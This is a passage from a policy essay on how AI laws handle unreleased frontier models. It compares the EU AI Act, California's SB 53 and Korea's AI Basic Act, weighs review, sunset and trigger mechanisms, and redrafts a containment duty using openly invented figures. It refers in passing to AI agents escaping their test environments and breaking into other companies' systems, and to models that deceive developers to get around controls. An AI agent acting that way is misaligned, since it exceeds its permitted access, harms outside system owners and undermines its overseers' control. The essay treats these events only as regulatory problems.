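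Under California's law, these large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. Pistillo quotes the clause requiring them to assess and manage catastrophic risk from "the internal use" of their frontier models, and contrasts it with the AI Act, which does not clearly mention such use. The developers must also send the state's emergency office regular summaries of these assessments.

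The law would not necessarily have required a report on the summer incidents. It defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a single incident causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Loss of control of a model is reportable only if it causes death or injury, though developers must also report some cases in which a model deceives them to get around their controls. A break-in at another company could meet none of these criteria. The law's trigger fits frontier AI better than the EU's does, but its definition of harm is narrower.

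Many duties in California's law remain general. A developer must explain how it decides whether a risk is acceptable, but the state does not set the limit. The EU's duties are similarly open on this point, and the difference over unreleased models comes from how each law is framed.

The law also requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend each year whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027. These reviews make an outdated threshold harder to ignore, but only the legislature can change the definitions. The reviews do not cover the definition of "catastrophic risk", which would probably exclude an incident like those of 2026.

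### Korea's "develop and provide"

*Testbed Europe* (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, 2026) groups South Korea's law with the AI Act as laws that treat AI as a product. South Korea's law places duties on businesses that provide AI, so it probably wouldn't cover a start-up that has trained a powerful model but not yet offered it to anybody, for much the same reason as the bank that uses its own software in-house.

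The answer is less clear for a company such as OpenAI, which already provides other models and so falls under the Act. The safety duty in Article 32 requires companies to deal with risks throughout an AI system's life cycle. It applies to systems above the computing threshold and does not expressly require that the company has released the system. The ministry could argue that the duty covers an existing provider's unreleased model. A company could answer that the Act regulates businesses only as providers of AI, so it does not cover a system they have not provided.

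The Act covers conduct abroad that affects Korea, so its text gives the ministry a stronger basis than the Commission has for acting when a foreign AI agent breaks into a local company. But an effect in Korea establishes only that the Act reaches conduct abroad. The ministry would still have to show that the company behind the agent owed a duty for that system, and that the system met all three conditions of the safety track.

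Korea's Act can apply to AI agents because its definition of an AI system covers systems with varying degrees of autonomy. An agent that a company offers to the public can fall under the rules on transparency, safety or high-impact AI. None of those rules specifies which systems an agent may enter or when a person must approve its actions, though one of the pending bills would require firms to limit agents' permissions in advance.

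| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | Korea's AI Basic Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers the duties for frontier models | Placing a model on the market | Starting to train a very large model | Being a business that develops and provides AI |
| Does it cover internal use? | Disputed | Yes, for catastrophic risk | Unclear |
| Does it cover an escape during testing? | Disputed, and the AI Office is making inquiries | Yes in principle, but the harm may be too small to report | Unclear, and the ministry has suspended most investigations |

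The grace period does not cover the most serious cases, so a serious enough incident could force the Korean ministry to take a position. Otherwise the ministry can avoid the question until it starts enforcing the Act, while the AI Office may have to answer it within weeks.

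## Which drafting choices make a law easier to correct?

The AI Act's market trigger will need to change if it turns out to suit frontier AI badly. By default, a law changes only when the legislature passes another one. Drafters can add quicker routes, or dates when officials must review the law, but most of these devices can change only some parts of it.

| Device | How it works | What it can change | How it can fail |
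|---|---|---|---|
| Review clause | Officials must assess the law by a set date | Nothing directly, though they can recommend any change | The assessment is late, or nobody acts on it |
| Sunset clause | A law or provision expires unless legislators renew it | Anything, including the frame | Legislators renew it without much thought, or a useful rule lapses |
| Delegated act | The executive amends listed parts, subject to a veto | Detail and some of the scope | The executive leaves the power unused, or uses it with little scrutiny |
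| Updatable code | Experts and firms revise a voluntary document | Detail | The firms that follow it have too much say in it |
| Regulatory sandbox | Firms test products for a limited time under an authority's supervision | Nothing directly, though it produces evidence | Few firms take part, and those that do are not typical |
| Automatic trigger | A duty starts or tightens when a measure crosses a set level | Detail and scope, in ways legislators foresaw | The measure stops tracking the harm |

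In *How Not to Embarrass the Future*, Dickinson and Frazier (2025) recommend sunset clauses because they shift the burden of proof to a rule's supporters, who must show that it still works. They also recommend "sunrise" clauses, which delay a law until certain conditions are met, such as the regulator having enough experts to enforce it. The Commission's first version of the Omnibus on AI included a similar mechanism for the high-risk duties, but legislators chose fixed dates instead.

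In *Adaptive AI Laws*, Skladany wants legislators to make more use of automatic triggers by passing rules now that take effect only if AI develops in a certain way. One rule might restrict children's access to AI if it harmed their education, and another might pay for more AI in schools if it helped. He argues that developers would gain stability, because they would know in advance how the law would change in response to what they do. But legislators can only write such rules for developments they foresee, and the first draft of the AI Act had no rules for general-purpose models.

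The AI Act's compute threshold triggers duties at 10^25 operations and does not adjust itself. Legislators could have indexed it, for example to a tenth of the largest known training run, so that it rose without anyone's decision. An indexed threshold would stop the law from spreading to ever more developers. But it would also exempt some models as larger ones appeared, even though a model that can help someone break into a hospital's network would be as dangerous as it was the year before.

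### What the Commission can change in the AI Act

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the official text of the Omnibus on AI, contains the current version of Article 97, which governs the Commission's delegated powers. Most of these powers, including the one over the compute threshold, last five years at a time, and Parliament or the Council can revoke them sooner.

| Part of the AI Act | Who can change it | Changed by early December 2026? |
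|---|---|---|
| Uses on the high-risk list | Commission, under Article 7 | Apparently not |
| The eight areas that the list covers | Parliament and Council | No |
| Conditions that exempt a listed system | Commission | Apparently not |
| Compute threshold and criteria for systemic risk | Commission | Apparently not |
| Duties that overlap with other product laws | Commission, by August 2027 | Apparently not |
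| Prohibited practices | Parliament and Council | Yes, with two additions in 2026 |
| Definitions and the market trigger | Parliament and Council | "Safety component" only |
| Starting dates | Parliament and Council | Yes |

Article 7 of the EU AI Act lets the Commission add a use to the high-risk list if the use falls within one of eight areas, such as employment or essential services, and is at least as risky as the uses already listed. The second condition makes the legislators' original choices the standard for later additions. If they listed only very risky uses, the Commission can't add a moderately risky one, but a single fairly harmless use on the list would let it add almost any other use in those areas.

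The Commission can also remove a use from the high-risk list if it shows that the use no longer poses a high risk and that removing it would not lower the overall level of protection. Schrepel (2025), however, states in *The Future-Proof Fantasy of AI Regulation* that the Commission can't remove uses.

Article 112 requires the Commission to assess once a year whether the high-risk list and the prohibitions need amending. Every four years it must also consider wider matters, including how well the supervision system works, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 112*. The first wider review, which will cover the eight areas themselves, is due by August 2028.

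Most of these powers therefore concern the Act's detail and scope. Only Parliament and the Council can change certain parts of it, including the market trigger, which matters most for unreleased models, and they can normally do so only after the Commission proposes an amendment.

### The first yearly review

The European Commission missed the August 2025 deadline for its first review (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI Act's bans, high-risk use cases first review expected in April*) and finished nine months late. Its *Report Adopted Pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) drew on consultations with member states, 547 responses from the public and 3,791 incidents in an OECD database, which collects them mostly from news stories. Almost half of the incidents fell outside the Act or were already covered well enough by other EU laws. The Commission examined about 30% of the incidents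 more closely. All of this evidence dated from July 2025 or earlier, before the Grok episode.

The Commission found one probable gap in the prohibitions, AI that generates child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. But on 7 May 2026, 13 days before the Commission adopted its findings, negotiators had agreed to ban such systems. Officials may have helped earlier, since Bertuzzi reports that by March they had told a member of Parliament that the existing bans did not apply, but legislators were already pushing for the change.

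The Commission concluded that it was too early to judge almost everything else, because authorities had not begun to enforce the prohibitions and the high-risk duties did not yet apply. Most member states agreed. The Omnibus has since postponed those duties to December 2027 at the earliest, so the next yearly reviews will also take place before authorities can enforce them.

The Commission did name some uses to watch, and these show how the eight areas limit Article 7. AI that helps collect debts might fit under essential services, so the Commission could probably add it on its own. AI companions and self-help chatbots are harder to place. The Commission found that most self-help chatbots fit none of the uses already listed as high-risk, and they do not obviously belong to any of the eight areas. If they turn out to harm people's mental health, making them high-risk would probably take a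 full amendment.

### Proposals for laws that adapt

Schrepel argues that broad wording alone can't make a law adapt. His main example is the 2021 draft of the AI Act, which sorted AI systems by purpose. Even a generous reading of "purpose" could not have made that scheme fit general-purpose models, and he thinks legislators could add a chapter on them only because the Act was still a draft. His argument is persuasive about the Act's categories but less so about its definitions. The broad definition of an "AI system" worked for ChatGPT, and the GDPR's general terms have worked for AI training, though with a good deal of uncertainty.

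Besides the machine-readable reporting and compulsory triggers he wants for the AI Act, he proposes four changes:

1. Separate a law's lasting principles from its technical rules, so that officials can update thresholds and test methods quickly.
2. Collect data continuously, not only for scheduled reviews.
3. Let more bodies start a review. For instance, member states with at least 35% of the EU's population could demand one.
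4. Give expert bodies the job of recording what worked, and coordinate them across related laws.

He would also require each scheduled review to end in either a proposed change or a reasoned defence of the existing rule, which would make it harder for officials to keep putting off a decision.

The first proposal helps only if legislators can tell which parts of a law will become outdated. In the AI Act, they treated the market trigger as fundamental and the compute threshold as technical. The threshold has become outdated, as they expected, but the summer's incidents suggest that the trigger may have too. A modular law would make a provision wrongly treated as fundamental harder to correct than the rest of the text. The third proposal would help more, since it would allow someone other than the Commission to put the trigger on the agenda.

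Schrepel also accepts that monitoring is lopsided. A regulator can count incidents and compliance costs, but not the products firms never built because of the rules.

Dickinson and Frazier are more sceptical of legislation. They warn that statutes are "sticky" and that a large state's mistake can spread. California's flammability rule for furniture became in effect a national standard and filled American homes with flame retardants whose health risks people understood only later. If legislators must act, they want the statute to name who will review it, by what measures, and which findings would lead to repeal. They doubt that American legislators will do this, since voters reward visible action and a revision can look like an admission of error. They would rather leave most problems to the courts, as Dickinson also argues in his longer defence of existing law.

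A full amendment can also leave the main problem in place. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the Omnibus changes "more cosmetic than real" and says Brussels only bought itself time. She thinks the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding, and the Omnibus did leave most of them as they were. Her description is too harsh, though, for the new prohibitions and the clearer definition of "safety component".

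### Do review and sunset clauses lead to revision?

The evidence on what laws contain is better than the evidence on what happens after they pass. Schrepel examined eight EU digital laws from 2022 to 2024 against 14 criteria. About three quarters required regulators to collect data on the law's effects, but only two required data in machine-readable form. In all eight, only the Commission could start a revision. These figures describe the laws' design, not how often a review changes anything.

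The GDPR requires the European Commission to report on the law every four years, and the Commission did so in 2020 and 2024. Neither report led directly to a proposal to reword the law's central terms. The Commission made such a proposal in November 2025, when simplifying digital law had become a political priority.

The best-known American sunset clause had mixed results. Congress set several surveillance powers in the Patriot Act of 2001 to expire at the end of 2005, then made most of them permanent and kept extending the rest. Another expiry date arrived in 2015, two years after Edward Snowden revealed that the government was collecting phone records in bulk, and Congress ended that programme. The remaining powers lapsed in March 2020 because legislators could not agree on terms for renewing them. The expiry dates gave critics a chance to force a debate, but they had little effect until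 Snowden's disclosures gave the critics evidence.

In AI law so far, an approaching start date has prompted legislators to revise laws more reliably than a review clause has. Colorado replaced its AI Act, and EU legislators passed the Omnibus, shortly before the original duties were due to begin. But these deadlines favour the firms about to face new duties, because they alarm those firms, while the people the law would have protected often don't know what they are about to lose. The quickest changes therefore tend to be delays and exemptions.

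### Objections to adaptable laws

Firms may find it hard to plan if the rules keep changing. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, describes the compute threshold as an early test of whether the EU can be both adaptable and predictable. As of April 2026, experts and governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold, but it had not committed to doing so. Schrepel argues that firms can plan around change if they know when reviews will happen and what will prompt them. Knowing when a rule may change doesn't tell firms what it will become, however, so they also need notice before a new rule applies. Leaving an outdated threshold in place also makes planning harder, because developers must guess how seriously the regulator will enforce it.

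Each review also gives lobbyists another opportunity to influence the law. Public responses to the Commission's consultation included 150 from companies and 93 from associations, compared with 56 from civil society organisations and five from consumer groups. These numbers do not show whose arguments prevailed, but an organisation with a legal department can more easily respond to a consultation every year. Lobbying matters even more under a sunset clause, because supporters have to win a vote in each chamber to keep the law, while opponents may only need to delay one of those votes.

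Delegated acts raise a question of democratic control. Parliament and the Council can reject one but can't amend it, and rejection by Parliament takes a majority of all its members, or 361 of 720, however many vote. The EU treaties limit such acts to "non-essential" elements of a law. The Commission's new power over duties that overlap with other product laws stretches that limit, because it covers core requirements such as human oversight.

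The most practical objection is that regulators may lack the staff to learn. According to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), which summarises an internal note, the Commission prioritised reviewing the compute threshold and set aside work on the systemic-risk criteria. AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026* (2026) found only eight national contact points listed by March 2026, and no member state had reported a finished sandbox by April. Uuk reports that the Act's Advisory Forum, which brings in outside views, adopted its rules of procedure on 16 November 2026, more than two years after the Act entered into force. In a preamble to the Omnibus, legislators asked the Commission to give the AI Office enough permanent experts but did not set a number or provide funding.

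Staffing matters more for an adaptable law than for a fixed one. If nobody has time to use the provisions for revising the law, firms still face uncertainty about possible changes, and the public gets none of the benefit of corrections.

### Rewriting a vague duty

Suppose legislators want to cover agents that escape during testing, and the first draft reads: "Developers shall take appropriate measures to keep AI agents inside their test environments." It does not mention which developers it covers, whom it protects or how anyone would find out whether it works. A version that is easier to correct might have four parts:

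1. Purpose: the duty protects the owners of outside computer systems, whether or not the developer ever sells the agent.
2. Provisional threshold: the duty applies to agents built on models trained with more than 10^26 operations.
3. Data: every developer of a model above 10^25 operations reports its hours of agent testing, each escape and the compute used to train the model involved.
4. Review: by the end of 2029 the regulator must propose a new threshold or explain why the old one should stay, and report on whether the duty starts at the right moment. Any change applies a year after publication. If the regulator does neither, the threshold falls to 10^25.

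The first part gives a court a reason to reject the argument that an agent was never on the market. The phrase "appropriate measures" stays general because the best ways to contain an agent will change. Some invented results illustrate why the data requirement covers more models than the duty does.

| | 2028 | 2029 |
|---|---|---|
| Hours of agent testing | 2 million | 6 million |
| Escapes | 4 | 6 |
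| Escapes per million hours | 2 | 1 |
| Escapes by models below 10^26 | 0 | 3 |

Escapes rose by half, but developers did three times as much testing, so the escape rate halved. A trigger based on the number of escapes alone would have tightened the rules while containment was improving. However, half of the escapes in 2029 involved models the duty did not cover, which suggests the threshold is too high. If only covered developers had reported, the regulator would have seen a fall from four escapes to three and might have left the threshold alone.

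The default in the fourth part affects who benefits from delay. If nothing happened when the regulator missed its deadline, developers who benefit from the old threshold would have good reason to welcome the delay. A fall to 10^25 gives them a reason to want a decision, but it also gives campaigners for stricter rules a reason to prefer delay. No default avoids this problem for both sides, so legislators have to choose whether they would rather risk a threshold that is too high or one that is too low while they wait.

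The redraft has other limits. Developers would count their own agents' escapes, so the regulator would need the power and staff to check the counts. Compute would still be only a rough guide to what an agent can do. If the review found that the duty starts at the wrong moment, it could only recommend an amendment, though legislators would by then have two years of evidence to draw on.
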